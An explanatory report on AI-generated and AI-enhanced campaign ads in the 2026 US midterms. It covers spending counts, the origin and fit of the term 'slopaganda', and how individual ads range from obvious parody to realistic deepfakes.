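# "Slopaganda" and AI campaign ads in the 2026 US midterms: from obvious parody to realistic deepfake

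## What were the AI campaign ads of the 2026 midterms?

In the campaign for the US midterm elections of November 3, 2026, candidates and outside groups ran more than 200 ads made partly or wholly with artificial intelligence. Some were obvious cartoons, while others were realistic depictions of opponents saying things they had never said. Deck (2026) reported in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* that spending to promote such ads was more than 3,000 times that of the 2024 cycle. Some researchers and journalists call this material "slopaganda", a word that dates from early 2025.

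Midterm elections fall halfway through a president's four-year term. The 2026 midterms decided every seat in the House of Representatives and about a third of the Senate, and so determined control of Congress for the last two years of Donald Trump's presidency. Many states also elected a governor.

Candidates, parties and outside groups pay for campaign ads. The best-known outside groups are super PACs, political action committees that may raise and spend unlimited money as long as they don't coordinate their spending with a candidate. Up to March 1, 2026, outside groups accounted for almost 65 percent of ad spending in House races and 61 percent in Senate races, while candidates paid for most of it in races for governor, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *Groups account for over 60 percent of spending* (2026). The project is a university research group that tracks US election ads,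 and nearly every figure on AI ads in this campaign comes from it. Political scientists Erika Franklin Fowler, Michael Franz and Travis Ridout direct it.

Television still takes the largest share of the money, though a shrinking part of that goes to broadcast. The Wesleyan Media Project estimated that broadcast TV accounted for 43 percent of the $2.23 billion spent by mid-June, and streaming for 27 percent. Most of the rest went to local cable and to online platforms such as Meta and Google. Campaign videos also circulate on social media without paid placement. Fans made many of the AI videos that brought the California candidate Spencer Pratt to public notice, according to FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* (2026), and Pratt shared them on his own pages. Such videos can reach many people without being counted in estimates of ad spending.

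### What counts as an AI ad

An AI-generated ad is a political ad whose pictures, video or voices come wholly or mainly from AI tools. An AI-enhanced ad uses AI tools to alter or add to ordinary material. Most counts combine the two, and "AI ad" usually means either. Some AI ads merely use AI to replace a stock shot of a handshake, as *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) noted. At the other extreme, AI supplies a candidate's likeness.

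A deepfake is AI-made video, image or audio that shows a real person doing or saying something they never did or said. A parody imitates and exaggerates its target for ridicule, and its maker expects the audience to notice the imitation. An ad can be both. *AI ads skewed Talarico's words and positions* (Tuquero, 2026) describes an ad published in June by the conservative group Citizens for Sanity, in which James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, appears in a dress and sings a reworked number from *The Sound of Music*. An ad that uses AI only to generate a skyline or an anonymous crowd can be neither.

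An AI disclaimer is text or speech in an ad telling the audience that the ad's makers used AI. One ad from Talarico's Republican opponent, Ken Paxton, carried the line "Certain video content in this ad was generated with artificial intelligence." The disclaimer appeared at the bottom of the screen 20 seconds in, according to *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* (Dale Leal, 2026).

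Much of what campaigns do with AI falls outside these definitions. Political professionals use it to draft scripts, analyze data and write fundraising emails. *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood, 2026) cites a trade survey in which 83 percent of them said they use AI for work at least weekly, up from 59 percent a year earlier. An ad with a chatbot-written script and ordinary footage looks like any other ad. Spending on AI ads is also different from spending by the AI industry, whose super PACs had put $43.3 million into congressional races by mid-July (WYSU, 2026). The industry's spending is meant to shape AI regulation, whether or not the ads were made with AI.

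Generative AI lets ad-makers show an opponent in a compromising scene by writing a prompt, where they once needed real footage, an actor or expensive effects. The Brennan Center, in an explainer on generative AI in political advertising, described the new software as inexpensive, usable with almost no training and capable of seemingly limitless output. Speed also matters because campaigns work to election deadlines. Scott Babwah Brennen, who directs New York University's Center on Technology Policy, told Michigan Public (2026) that AI parody continues a centuries-old tradition of satire, but that its scale, speed and perhaps realism are new.

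Actual prices are hard to find. EconoTimes' *AI-Assisted Political Ads Draw More Than $137 Million Ahead of U.S. Midterms* (2026) gives one possible example. In September a federal filing listed $12,187.50 for media production and $80,000 for media, both spent against Abdul El-Sayed, a Senate candidate in Michigan whom an AI ad had attacked. If both sums were for that ad, production made up about 13 percent of the spending. But the filing doesn't name a specific ad, and there is no price for a comparable conventional shoot to show whether AI saved money. AI very plausibly makes ads cheaper, but this one filing isn't enough to show how much cheaper it makes an ad fit for television.

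### How the Wesleyan Media Project counts them

No public register of AI ads exists, so the Wesleyan Media Project compiles its own list, using a method described in *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026). Researchers follow news reports about AI ads, search for ads that carry an AI disclaimer, and include ads that AdImpact, a commercial firm that tracks political advertising, has reported as containing AI material. The project's own coders, who already watch political ads, also flag any that seem to contain AI visuals, and the team checks those ads. To estimate total spending, the project adds up AdImpact's estimates of what sponsors spent on each ad on the list.

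The totals are minimums, as the project acknowledges. Federal law does not require a disclaimer when an ad uses AI, and neither do many states, so an unlabeled ad is counted only if someone notices signs of AI. Franz has said that the team catches obvious deepfakes, such as an ad from the Maine governor's race in which Barack Obama pats a Republican candidate on the back, but misses subtler uses. *Political Candidates Spending An Obscene Amount of Money on AI-Generated Election Slop* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes Fowler as saying of some of the labeled ads that without the disclaimer "it would be hard to know that AI was there." The platforms' own labels have not helped much. CSMaP's *When it Comes to Understanding AI's Impact on Elections* reports that New York University researchers trying to collect AI ads from the 2024 election had to look through the Meta and Google ad libraries manually, because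 the data they could export did not include the AI labels.

The dollar figures run high in one respect, though, because they include everything a sponsor spent on an ad, even if AI made only one background shot. The "$137 million on AI ads" is therefore the total spent on ads with some AI in them. Most of it presumably bought airtime, and very little can have gone to AI tools.

The project published three counts before the election:

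| Date of release | Ads found | Estimated spending | Republican share of ads | Democratic share of ads | Ads with an AI disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 28 | 33 | $19.7 million | 70% | 18% | 48% |
| September 4 | 164 | just under $80 million | 80% | 11% | 31% |
| October 15 | 220 | more than $137 million | 81% | 12% | 27% |

The October count runs through October 11 and covers ads in 34 states. The project had found less than $50,000 in such spending for the whole 2024 cycle.

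Some of the growth during 2026 comes from more thorough searching. When the Wesleyan Media Project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026) gave the first count in May, staff had only just begun coding ads, so the count relied on press reports and disclaimers. Some of the ads on the September list may have already been running in the spring. Still, 20 of the first 33 ads had premiered since the start of April, and more thorough searching alone cannot explain the rise from $50,000 to $137 million.

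The same shift in method makes the disclaimer figures hard to compare over time. Labeled ads fell from about half the list in May to just over a quarter in October. A search for disclaimers finds only ads that have them, so the labeled share was bound to drop once coders began adding ads they had spotted by eye, even if sponsors had changed nothing. The later figures are the better guide, but the true share without a disclaimer is probably higher still, because unlabeled ads are the most likely to escape notice. In September, the 69 percent of ads without a disclaimer accounted for 78 percent of the spending, so they were more expensive on average than the labeled ads.

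The $187 million figure appeared after the election. Deck took it from reporting by Loreben Tuquero at Poynter, a journalism institute, and does not say who did the counting, though the comparison with 2024 fits Wesleyan's baseline. He also writes that 90 percent of the ads came from Republican-affiliated groups, which is harder to reconcile with the October list, where about 42 of the 220 ads were not Republican. For those 42 to make up only a tenth of the total, the list would have had to nearly double in the last three weeks, with every new ad Republican. The 90 percent is probably a share of spending, which would be a small increase from 88 percent in October.

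### Why most of them were Republican

In September, Republican candidates and pro-Republican groups accounted for 80 percent of the ads and 83 percent of the spending, compared with 11 and 14 percent for the Democratic side. The rest included issue ads and ads for independents. By October, the Republican share of spending had risen to 88 percent.

Republicans were spending more on advertising in general, but by a much smaller margin. The Wesleyan Media Project (2026) found $267 million in ad spending for Republican Senate candidates and $196 million for Democrats between September 28 and October 11, a split of about 58 to 42.

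Ridout's explanation to Rogelberg was that campaigns are slow to adopt a new technique because they worry how their own base will react. Republican leaders, especially Trump, have so vocally supported building AI infrastructure that Ridout thinks Republican voters are more likely to tolerate an AI ad or even enjoy it. This is partly plausible, but the infrastructure argument is shaky because a Gallup poll that Rogelberg cites found 63 percent of Republicans opposed to a data center in their own area. FiftyPlusOne's simpler explanation is that Trump's fondness for posting AI images made it acceptable for Republican candidates to do the same.

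Attitudes toward AI among the people who make the ads also differ by party. Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) found Republican strategists enthusiastic and many Democratic operatives wary, partly over privacy. In a survey of consultants reported by FiftyPlusOne, 20 percent of Republicans and 11 percent of Democrats thought it ethical to produce an ad entirely with AI and not disclose it. With disclosure, 68 percent of Republicans and 56 percent of Democrats thought it ethical. These differences are modest, yet the Democratic side sponsored only about one in nine AI ads.

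Calculation may account for part of the rest. According to Tech Times UK's *Voters Could See a Flood of AI Political Ads in US Midterms* (2026), Democrats largely avoided fabricated attack videos and were betting that voters' unease would turn the technology into a liability for those who used it. They had some grounds for the bet. In a September poll of likely voters, which Greenwood reported, 95 percent called it unacceptable for a campaign to make an AI video of an opponent saying something the opponent never said. (Disapproving of an ad in a poll is not the same as being unmoved by it.)

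The method may also exaggerate the gap. Wesleyan's researchers most easily find conspicuous ads, such as those that make news or put an opponent in an absurd scene. If Democratic ad-makers used AI mainly for background shots and touch-ups, more of their work would have gone unnoticed, though nobody has measured this. Closing a gap of 81 to 12 would take a great many unnoticed Democratic ads, so the direction of the imbalance seems reliable, though its exact size is uncertain.

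### Did AI ads take a quarter of midterm ad spending?

Wilkins wrote in October that AI ads had accounted for "nearly a quarter" of all spending on midterm political advertising, but this share compares figures that cover different periods and races. It comes from dividing $137 million by $565 million, which gives 24 percent. The $565 million, from Wesleyan's release of March 5, covers only House and Senate races up to March 1. The $137 million runs to October 11 and includes races for governor, such as the Oklahoma race that Wilkins's own example of an AI ad comes from.

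Adding the governors' races raises the March figure to about $1.02 billion and lowers the AI share to 13 percent. By May 28, total spending on congressional and governors' races was just under $2 billion, which lowers the share to about 7 percent. By August 9, the total was almost $3 billion, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *In House, Dems focus more on cost of living* (2026), and the share falls to roughly 4.6 percent. All of these percentages still overstate the AI share, because they divide October's AI spending by a total from months earlier.

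The spending total closest in date to the AI count is AdImpact's estimate of more than $10 billion in campaign ads, which Dale Leal reported in late October. It covers official campaigns and outside groups, and may include some contests that Wesleyan's researchers did not search for AI. The AI ads the project had found come to less than 1.4 percent of that total, and even the post-election figure of $187 million is under 2 percent. The AI count is a minimum, so the true share must be somewhat higher, but a quarter of the total would be $2.5 billion, about 18 times what the project had found.

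## Where did the word "slopaganda" come from, and does it fit campaign ads?

By October 2026 reporters were calling some of these ads "slopaganda", a blend of "slop" and "propaganda". Three academics had given the word its best-known definition in March 2025. They were worried about automated content in large enough quantities to shape what whole populations believe, so the word doesn't closely fit a single campaign commercial.

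### From "slop" to "slopaganda"

The blog Making Science Public (2026) traces "slop" to the 14th century, when it meant dung or slime. From the 17th century it meant liquid waste, and in the 20th people began using it for bad television. By about 2022, according to Mental Floss, users of forums such as 4chan were applying it to images from early AI generators, which had melting faces and warped backgrounds.

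The AI sense of "slop" spread widely in 2024. That May, the software developer Simon Willison adopted it as a name for AI-generated content that is "both unrequested and unreviewed". By that definition, a picture that someone asked a chatbot for is not slop, and neither is AI-written text that a person checked before publishing. Making Science Public notes that some people now call any AI-generated content slop, while Columbia IGP's *AI Slop and the Information Ecosystem* (2026) reserves the word for high-volume material generated quickly to win engagement.

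Michał Klincewicz of Tilburg University, Mark Alfano of Macquarie University and the independent scholar Amir Ebrahimi Fard said they coined "slopaganda", but the word had appeared at least three times before. Merriam-Webster's entry *slopaganda* records its use in The Pathfinder, a Washington weekly, on July 25, 1925, as a label for some Hollywood gossip. "Slop" there probably meant sentimental gush. Friedman (2026), in *slopaganda*, a post to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, cites an Urban Dictionary entry from February 2024 that defines the word as quickly produced, weak propaganda and does not mention AI.

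The nearest precedent is a post on X by Daniel Keller from November 24, 2024, which the word historian Barry Popik reproduces in *Slopocalypse (slop + apocalypse)*. Keller listed a dozen joke compounds, including "sloptimism", "slopulism" and "slopaganda", and asked what he was missing. He didn't define any of them, so the three academics have a good claim to the definition, though not to the word itself. The pun is an easy one, and several people probably came up with it independently.

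### What the three academics meant by it

Their paper starts from an existing account of propaganda as the intentional manipulation of beliefs for political ends. It defines "slop" as unwanted AI-generated content, which keeps roughly half of Willison's definition and drops the part about review. Slopaganda is then unwanted AI-generated content that someone spreads to manipulate beliefs for political ends. They pointed out that nobody could test this definition against ordinary usage, because the word wasn't in ordinary use yet.

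They thought slopaganda differed from older propaganda partly because generative AI can tailor a message to one person, whereas a poster or a radio broadcast gave everyone the same one. AI also increases the scale, scope and speed of propaganda. It makes claims easier to repeat, and people tend to find a claim more believable once they have met it several times. Repetition can work even if no single item is very convincing, though they also cited evidence that generative AI writes more persuasive disinformation than people do. One of their examples was News Corp Australia, which was reportedly publishing 3,000 AI-written "local" stories a week.

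Most of these are differences of degree. Governments that controlled the radio could already repeat a message to a mass audience, and campaigns were aiming online ads at narrow groups of voters before generative AI. But the ability to produce a separate message for each person, in unlimited numbers and at almost no cost, seems new.

The researchers also excluded one-off fakes from the 2024 US election, such as the video with a cloned Kamala Harris voice that Elon Musk shared on X. So an item could be AI-made, political and widely seen without being slopaganda. UTS's *Slopaganda a new word for AI spin* (2025) reported that they suggested warning people in advance about misleading content, better moderation tools for detecting AI, and even a global wealth tax to limit the political influence of corporations and oligarchs. These remedies also focus on a flood of content and the people who can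 pay for one, and would do little about a single misleading ad.

By May 2026, Alfano, Klincewicz and Ebrahimi Fard had changed the definition. *Slopaganda*, their slides for a talk, gives a "tentative definition" in which the manipulation targets "beliefs and other attitudes". The list of distinguishing features is also shorter. It includes scale (how much someone can produce), speed (how quickly it spreads) and scope (the size of the audience), but not individual targeting or repetition.

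Because of its three extra words, the 2026 definition covers campaign ads that the 2025 one doesn't, such as a video that makes voters despise a candidate without convincing them of any fact about the candidate.

### How the word reached the midterms

President Trump's social media posts did much to link "slop" to politics. In the spring of 2025, 404 Media's *The AI Slop Presidency* counted at least seven AI-generated or AI-altered items his administration had posted over one weekend, including a picture of Trump as pope. In January 2026 commentators began using "slopaganda" for the White House's images. The same month The Verge, in a passage that Friedman quotes, used "slopagandists" for right-wing influencers whose work "does not need to be based in fact", a description that doesn't mention AI.

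Trump's feed has the volume that the 2025 paper described. The Irish Times' *Inside Donald Trump's AI slopaganda machine* (2026) counted more than 2,700 posts on Truth Social by late May, over 19 a day, almost half with images or video. Many of those images were presumably ordinary photographs. Kathleen Hall Jamieson, who directs the Annenberg Public Policy Center, told the newspaper that the AI material extends Trump's verbal rhetoric: "it aggrandises him and it denigrates those he opposes."

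The war that the United States and Israel began with Iran in late February 2026 made the word much better known. Iranian groups and sympathisers put out AI-generated videos with Lego figures and rap lyrics. New Lines Magazine's *Slopaganda Comes of Age* describes one in which a panicking Lego Trump sinks into a pile of files about Jeffrey Epstein, and a gravestone gives Trump's dates as 1946–2026. The videos drew millions of views. KQED's *Iran Is Winning the Slopaganda War*, for which Klincewicz gave an interview, called them "surprisingly high quality".

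The people who coined "slopaganda" accepted this wider use. Their essay on the war, Interaksyon's *Slopaganda wars*, applies the word to the Lego videos and describes propaganda as communication meant to manipulate emotions, attention and memory as well as beliefs. That description fits the videos, since nobody could mistake a Lego Trump for real footage of the president. But people sought out and shared the videos because they enjoyed them, so it is hard to see how such content is "unwanted".

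Merriam-Webster defines slopaganda as "propaganda made with AI", in whole or in part. Under this definition, the material doesn't have to be produced in large quantities, be of low quality or be unwelcome to anyone. The entry's modern examples all date from April and May 2026.

Some researchers still use the word much as the 2025 paper did, for automated political content produced in bulk. *Propaganda Forensics* (2026) applies it to texts from Storm-1516, a pro-Russian operation that spreads invented or reframed news, largely through a network of news-style websites called CopyCop. The study's evidence that a language model wrote the texts includes prompts left in by mistake and large amounts of near-duplicate wording.

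The discussion extended to American campaign videos over the summer. In July Marwick (2026), research director at the institute Data & Society, wrote in The Bulwark's *The Slop Doctrine* that researchers call the political use of AI slop "slopaganda". Her examples included a mocked-up Time cover of Trump, ads that made James Talarico appear to sing musical numbers, and "over-the-top attack ads". On October 1 the Washington Post used the word in the headline of a story about midterm advertising, *Secret weapon or 'slopaganda'* (Shuham, 2026). A week later, in *Vermont's 'slopaganda' problem*, Flavin (2026) used it for AI-generated political content in general.

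### Testing the definition on one ad

Shuham's main example is an ad that a Republican super PAC released in April against Sherrod Brown, Ohio's Democratic Senate candidate, who had lost his seat two years earlier and was trying to return. In the ad, a lifelike AI version of Brown lingers at the end of a birthday party, picks at the leftover cake and pockets a noisemaker. A woman in the kitchen complains to her husband that the guest "just won't leave", and a narrator adds, "Party's over, Sherrod."

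The ad easily meets some parts of the 2025 definition. AI generated its central figure, a super PAC released it to the public, and the purpose was to defeat Brown.

"Unwanted" is much harder to apply. The super PAC wanted the ad, and somebody there presumably approved all of it, so it isn't slop in Willison's sense of unreviewed content. If an ad is unwanted because viewers didn't ask for it, then nearly all advertising qualifies. If "unwanted" means that the audience would rather not have seen it, the answer varies by viewer and by ad. One AI video for Spencer Pratt's campaign for mayor of Los Angeles got more than five million views on X, according to Marwick's essay in The Bulwark, and many of those viewers were presumably glad to watch.

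It's also unclear whether the ad manipulates beliefs. Its message that Brown has hung around in politics too long is an opinion, and its makers didn't need anyone to believe that he took a noisemaker. If an actor in a Brown mask had played the same scene, most people would have called it ordinary ridicule. AI adds a face that looks like Brown's own, which may make him seem pathetic in a way that an actor could not, but that affects viewers' attitudes more than their beliefs. The ad therefore fits the 2026 slides better than the 2025 paper.

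Campaign ads fit the term least well on the features that were supposed to set slopaganda apart, personalization and volume. On broadcast television, every viewer in a market sees the same commercial. Streaming services can choose which households receive an ad, but that is far from generating a different ad for each person. There are also relatively few of them. By early October, Franz and Ridout (2026), in *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, had found fewer ads than the number of AI stories News Corp Australia was said to publish in a single morning. Their totals average about $470,000 per ad. Sponsors who spend that much to show one video have chosen it with some care, whereas a slop producer can post thousands of items and see which ones spread.

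The exception is the paper's point about familiarity, which applies to television campaigns because they depend on showing the same ad to the same people repeatedly. But it applied equally to television ads long before AI.

On balance, the anti-Brown ad is not slopaganda in the original sense. Like the Harris voice clone, which the authors excluded, it is a single fake with a large audience. By their reasoning, the term would better fit a whole campaign season's output, or hundreds of variations on an attack from one sponsor.

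Some websites in the midterms were closer to the paper's example of automated local news. *Falsi giornali locali e slopaganda* (Capoccia, 2026), an article for the Italian fact-checking site Facta, describes sites with names such as "Ohio Pulse" and "Iowa Voice" that posed as independent local newspapers. Well-funded groups on both the Democratic and Republican sides set them up to publish partisan stories. If AI wrote most of those stories, the sites fit the 2025 definition far better than a television commercial does.

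### The case for using the word broadly

"Slopaganda" may still be a useful word for campaign ads even if they don't fit its original definition. The best argument for using it is that AI political content has enough in common to need a name. It's cheap to produce and plentiful, and the people who share it often don't much care whether it is true.

Marwick sees AI slop as the continuation of an older style of right-wing art, such as Jon McNaughton's paintings of Trump as a football player or a warrior, which image generators have made cheaper, easier and faster to produce. She also argues that AI solves a practical problem for propagandists, because "the most useful lies have no photographable evidence." For example, there are no real photographs of Haitian immigrants eating pets, because it never happened, but anyone can generate an image of it.

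The slides by Alfano and colleagues include two examples of indifference to truth. Amy Kremer, a Republican National Committee member from Georgia, defended a picture on the ground that it was emblematic of people's suffering: "I don't know where this photo came from and honestly, it doesn't matter." The television host Chris Cuomo fell for a deepfake of the Democratic congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. When she corrected him he conceded the point, then went on to challenge her about what he called "the central claim". In both cases the fake had served its purpose, and learning that it was fake changed little. (Experiments on whether this happens to voters in general are a separate matter.)

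These arguments apply unevenly to paid ads. A super PAC that attacks a candidate on television has usually thought hard about which claims will hold up to scrutiny and which will backfire. The ads also don't all look like slop. Marwick describes slop's style as "airbrushed boring realism", lifeless surrealism or obvious errors, while Shuham calls the anti-Brown ad compelling and lifelike. The broad use of the word fits better for videos that supporters make and share online without paying for airtime.

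### The case against it

The main problem with using the word broadly is that it puts satire and deception under one label. *How Political Ads Became More Bizarre Than Ever* (Rahmanan, 2026) describes an ad from Ken Paxton's campaign in which an AI-generated Talarico rewrites the Book of Genesis to include six genders and illustrates it with a portrait of himself in a crown. Viewers aren't meant to mistake this for real footage. Another ad might show a candidate at an ordinary podium, calmly giving a speech he never gave. Merriam-Webster's definition covers both, so a reader told that an ad is "slopaganda" still doesn't know whether it was likely to fool anyone.

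Academics also disagree about the word. *Feed them slop* (2026), an article in the European Journal of Cultural Studies, contrasts slopaganda with deepfakes, which lead viewers to mistake AI video for reality. By that distinction, the Lego videos count as slopaganda but a realistic fake speech does not. The article also offers the rival term "agitslop". According to the Zurich research network DIZH, Roland Meyer, a professor of digital cultures in Zurich, sees slopaganda as participatory propaganda that countless accounts share and vary, with no central control and no identifiable author. A super PAC's ad has both, so it doesn't fit his definition, though the fan videos for Pratt come close. *Slopaganda* (2026), a sociology article published in July, stresses mass distribution and low effort, which would also exclude most high-budget television ads.

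The word is also an insult. Merriam-Webster says that people use it "disapprovingly", and Shuham attributes it to critics. Campaigns do not describe their own ads this way. Republicans and their allies sponsored about four in five of the AI ads that Wesleyan's researchers found, so the insult applies mostly to one party's ads, and Marwick's essay is explicitly about why the right likes this imagery. A Republican ad-maker could fairly object that the label condemns an ad before anyone has asked what is wrong with it. Contempt can also lead people to underestimate what they dismiss. Columbia IGP points out that critics dismissed tabloids, memes and reality TV and recognised their importance only later.

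More precise terms than "slopaganda" are available. An op-ed carried by ArcaMax complains that almost no critics of "AI slop" define it, and calls for a taxonomy running from jokey, obvious fabrications to fakes that show politicians saying things they never said. *Generative Propaganda* (2025), a study of AI in the politics of Taiwan and India, sorts material by whether the use of AI is obvious or hidden and whether the content promotes or attacks someone. *Scrutinizing the Many Faces of Political Deepfakes*, published by Tech Policy Press, divides deepfakes from the 2024 presidential election into "darkfakes", which are meant to deceive, unrealistic "fanfakes", which flatter their subject, and unrealistic "foefakes", which attack it. Fanfakes made up 43.5 percent of the total and foefakes 34.8 percent, so more than three-quarters were unrealistic, which labeling them all "slopaganda" would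 have hidden.

The anti-Brown ad is hard to place even in these categories, because "realistic" can describe either the picture or the event. The ad is plainly derogatory, but it looks too real to be a foefake and its story is too silly to be a darkfake. A viewer in Ohio could see at once that the party was a joke and still think the man at the table was the real Sherrod Brown, or an actor who looked remarkably like him.

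## How widely did the ads range, from cartoon parody to invented speech?

The AI ads of 2026 ranged from cartoons that nobody could mistake for real footage to lifelike videos in which candidates spoke lines written by their opponents. Shuham found campaigns using AI to dress candidates as superheroes, put a rifle-carrying Donald Trump in a foxhole, turn whole societies into Lego figures and "put words in opponents' mouths". Other ads fall outside this range because viewers would not notice the use of AI. Erika Franklin Fowler said that some labeled ads would look ordinary without the label.

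The range from parody to deepfake covers several scales, and the same ad can be near the parody end of one and the deepfake end of another. For example, a lifelike video can show something absurd, and an entirely fake video can quote its target accurately. The birthday-party ad against Sherrod Brown and several other ads that angered their targets are therefore hard to place on a single line.

### Picture, event, words, label and aim

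The ads differed most visibly in how realistic they looked. Senator John Cornyn of Texas attacked Ken Paxton, his rival for the Republican nomination, with a music video set to a parody of "Love Shack". Paxton was animated in it, so it was clearly not real footage. Lifelike videos show only small signs of AI. The Texas Tribune (2026) examined one from the Texas primaries in which the lips of a figure representing a politician named Orr did not match her voice, and her teeth were a different shape from those in real footage. But her clothes and surroundings closely resembled those in an interview she had given a Waco newspaper four years earlier, which could make the video more convincing to anyone who vaguely remembered the interview.

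How realistic a video looks is separate from whether the event it shows is plausible. James Talarico might well read his old posts aloud, but he is unlikely to sing show tunes in a dress. Scott Babwah Brennen told Michigan Public that realism is "a weird sort of concept" when the things are obviously fake. But a video can have a realistic face and voice even when what the person is doing is obviously fake. Plausibility also depends on the viewer. In one video, a lifelike Vikki Goodwin, the Democratic candidate for lieutenant governor of Texas, cheers for new taxes at a football game. A voter who already thinks Democrats love taxes may find that more plausible than her supporters do.

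The words in an ad can be the candidate's own, someone else's, or a mixture. They can also be real words put in a new order or spoken in a tone that changes their meaning. How authentic the words are has little to do with the picture, since an ad-maker can give a voice generator a real quotation as easily as an invented one.

The Wesleyan Media Project reports that just over a quarter of the ads had an AI disclaimer, but that figure counts all disclaimers alike, and they differ a great deal. The one in Paxton's ad about Talarico and the Bible appeared only briefly, in small text. An ad from the National Republican Senatorial Committee (NRSC), the party's campaign organization for Senate races, had a faint "AI generated" watermark in a corner. Neither notice identifies which parts are invented. Paxton's refers only to "certain video content", so a careful viewer could conclude that AI had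 made the picture and that the speech was genuine.

Finally, an ad can attack an opponent or flatter its sponsor. The table places seven videos on four of these scales. Two of the videos date from 2025, before most of the midterm campaign, but they show combinations that are hard to find elsewhere.

| Video | Sponsor and date | Picture | Event | Words | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Love Shack" | Cornyn's campaign, by March 2026 | Animated | Exaggerated scenes of corruption and infidelity | Rewritten song | Attacks Paxton |
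| Boxing match | Josh Gottheimer's campaign, probably 2025 | AI likenesses of two politicians | A figure of speech acted out | A narrator's | Flatters Gottheimer |
| Birthday party | Republican super PAC, April 2026 | Lifelike | Possible, but plainly a skit | A guest's and a narrator's | Attacks Brown |
| "My Favorite Things" | Citizens for Sanity, June 2026 | Lifelike | Absurd | Rewritten song | Attacks Talarico |
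| Rewriting Genesis | Paxton's campaign, September 2026 | Lifelike | Absurd | Past remarks worked into an invented monologue | Attacks Talarico |
| "Dramatic reading" | NRSC, spring 2026 | Lifelike | Plausible | Talarico's old posts with invented asides | Attacks Talarico |
| Schumer's quotation | NRSC, October 2025 | Lifelike | Plausible | A real quotation | Attacks Schumer |

Nearly every video in the table, including the boxing match, counts as a deepfake, so the word does little to distinguish them. The accuracy of a video's words also doesn't predict how easily it could be mistaken for real footage. The Schumer video has the most accurate words but is among the easiest to mistake for real. The words in the singing Talarico video are entirely invented, and hardly anyone would think he had really performed them.

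### Scenes that nobody was meant to believe

Caldwell (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Is Taking Over Political Campaigns*, describes the "Love Shack" video as showing an animated Paxton engaged in corruption and marital infidelity. The tune came from a 1989 hit by the B-52s, who issued a statement about the ad. In form, the video is the purest parody in the table, but the accusations behind it were serious. The Texas House had impeached Paxton over corruption allegations in 2023 (the state Senate acquitted him), and his wife cited adultery when she filed for divorce in 2025. Viewers could know the video was animated and still understand it as a factual charge against him. Despite the ad, Cornyn lost the runoff on May 26.

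Paxton's side also used AI against Cornyn. The Texas Tribune's examples include a Paxton video in which Cornyn dances with Jasmine Crockett, a Democratic congresswoman who was running for the same Senate seat. Like the Maine ad in which Barack Obama pats a Republican on the back, it uses physical contact to suggest a political friendship. Ad-makers have long suggested such friendships by pasting two photographs side by side, and voters know how to interpret that kind of montage. AI puts both people in one scene with no visible join. Michael Franz of the Wesleyan Media Project called the Maine ad obvious, but his team watches political ads professionally, and ordinary viewers may find it less so.

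Unlike the other ads, the boxing video is mainly about its sponsor. Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, fights Trump in the ring while a narrator says Gottheimer has "been fighting for people all his life". It depicts a campaign cliché literally and makes no false factual claim. In April 2026, *Campaigns Make Use of AI in Attacks* (Caldwell, 2026) presented it as a new video from a candidate for governor. But New Jersey elected its governor in November 2025, and Gottheimer had lost the Democratic primary that June, so the video very probably belongs to that earlier race. It is therefore weak evidence of how Democrats used AI in the midterms.

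The joke and the accusation are harder to separate in "My Favorite Things," which Citizens for Sanity released on June 9. According to the Washington Examiner's *AI deepfake ads invade midterm election campaigns* (2026), the group paid six figures for the campaign, and the song lasted 15 seconds. Tuquero reported that viewers had watched the online version millions of times. Talarico's outfit resembles the one Julie Andrews wore in *The Sound of Music*, and the lyrics adapt the song's "blue satin sashes" to refer to transgender children, with a line about "girls dosed with hormones".

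The costume and melody make it obvious that Talarico never gave this performance. But the first-person lyrics attribute to him a position on medical treatment for children, and they might still deceive viewers who don't know what he has said about it. Tuquero found that the group's ads skewed Talarico's words and positions, though one of their claims traced back to a real 2023 interview.

The Brown ad makes no such claim about policy. Brown's spokesperson, Lauren Chou, still accused allies of his opponent, Senator Jon Husted, of running "false advertisements" with fake pictures, Shuham reported. Husted's campaign would not discuss advertising it had not paid for. The images were fake, as Chou said, but she did not identify anything false they would lead viewers to believe about Brown. Franz thought the ad showed how much a campaign could do by placing an opponent "in a circumstance that makes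 your message clear". Here, the picture of a lonely man with a half-finished cake makes the point about Brown's time in office faster than a list of years would.

### Real words in a fake performance

The hardest ads to judge put some of a candidate's real words into a video of something that never happened. An early example was the NRSC's video of Chuck Schumer, the leader of the Senate Democrats. Glueck mentions it in *The age of artificial intelligence political ads is upon us* as a forerunner of this year's ads. During the government shutdown of October 2025, Schumer said in an interview published in print that "every day gets better for us", meaning that the politics of the dispute were moving in the Democrats' favor. The NRSC's video showed an AI-generated Schumer saying the sentence to the camera more than once.

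The quotation was accurate, but it came from print, so the ad-makers had to choose how Schumer would look and sound, how often he would repeat himself and where to stop. Each choice affected whether he came across as a tactician or as someone enjoying other people's hardship. A traditional attack ad would have shown the quotation as text, probably beside an unflattering photograph. Viewers would have seen separate elements that the ad-makers had put together, whereas in the AI version they see Schumer apparently saying the words.

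The NRSC went further with Talarico. In an ad that a narrator introduces as "a dramatic reading", a lifelike Talarico reads his old tweets aloud and comments on them. The tweets are real, but Shuham reports that the comments, such as "this one is touching", are made up.

The committee's communications director, Joanna Rodriguez, defended the ad in a Reuters report carried by The Express Tribune (2026), saying Democrats were "panicking after seeing and hearing James Talarico's own words." Talarico's spokesperson, JT Ennis, answered that Talarico's opponents were spending their time on deepfake videos to mislead people. The ad was one of three recent deepfake ads from national Republicans, according to the report.

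Rodriguez's defense works for the tweets. Talarico published them, voters are entitled to know about them, and "dramatic reading" is a fair warning that somebody is performing. But it fails for the asides, which are not his words, and which a viewer who didn't have the tweets would have trouble telling from the quotations. Though short, the asides matter because they make him seem to stand by the old posts today and to be rather pleased with them. A politician's present view of something he wrote years ago is a matter of fact, and often what voters want to know. Without the asides, the ad would be a harsh but mostly accurate use of his record.

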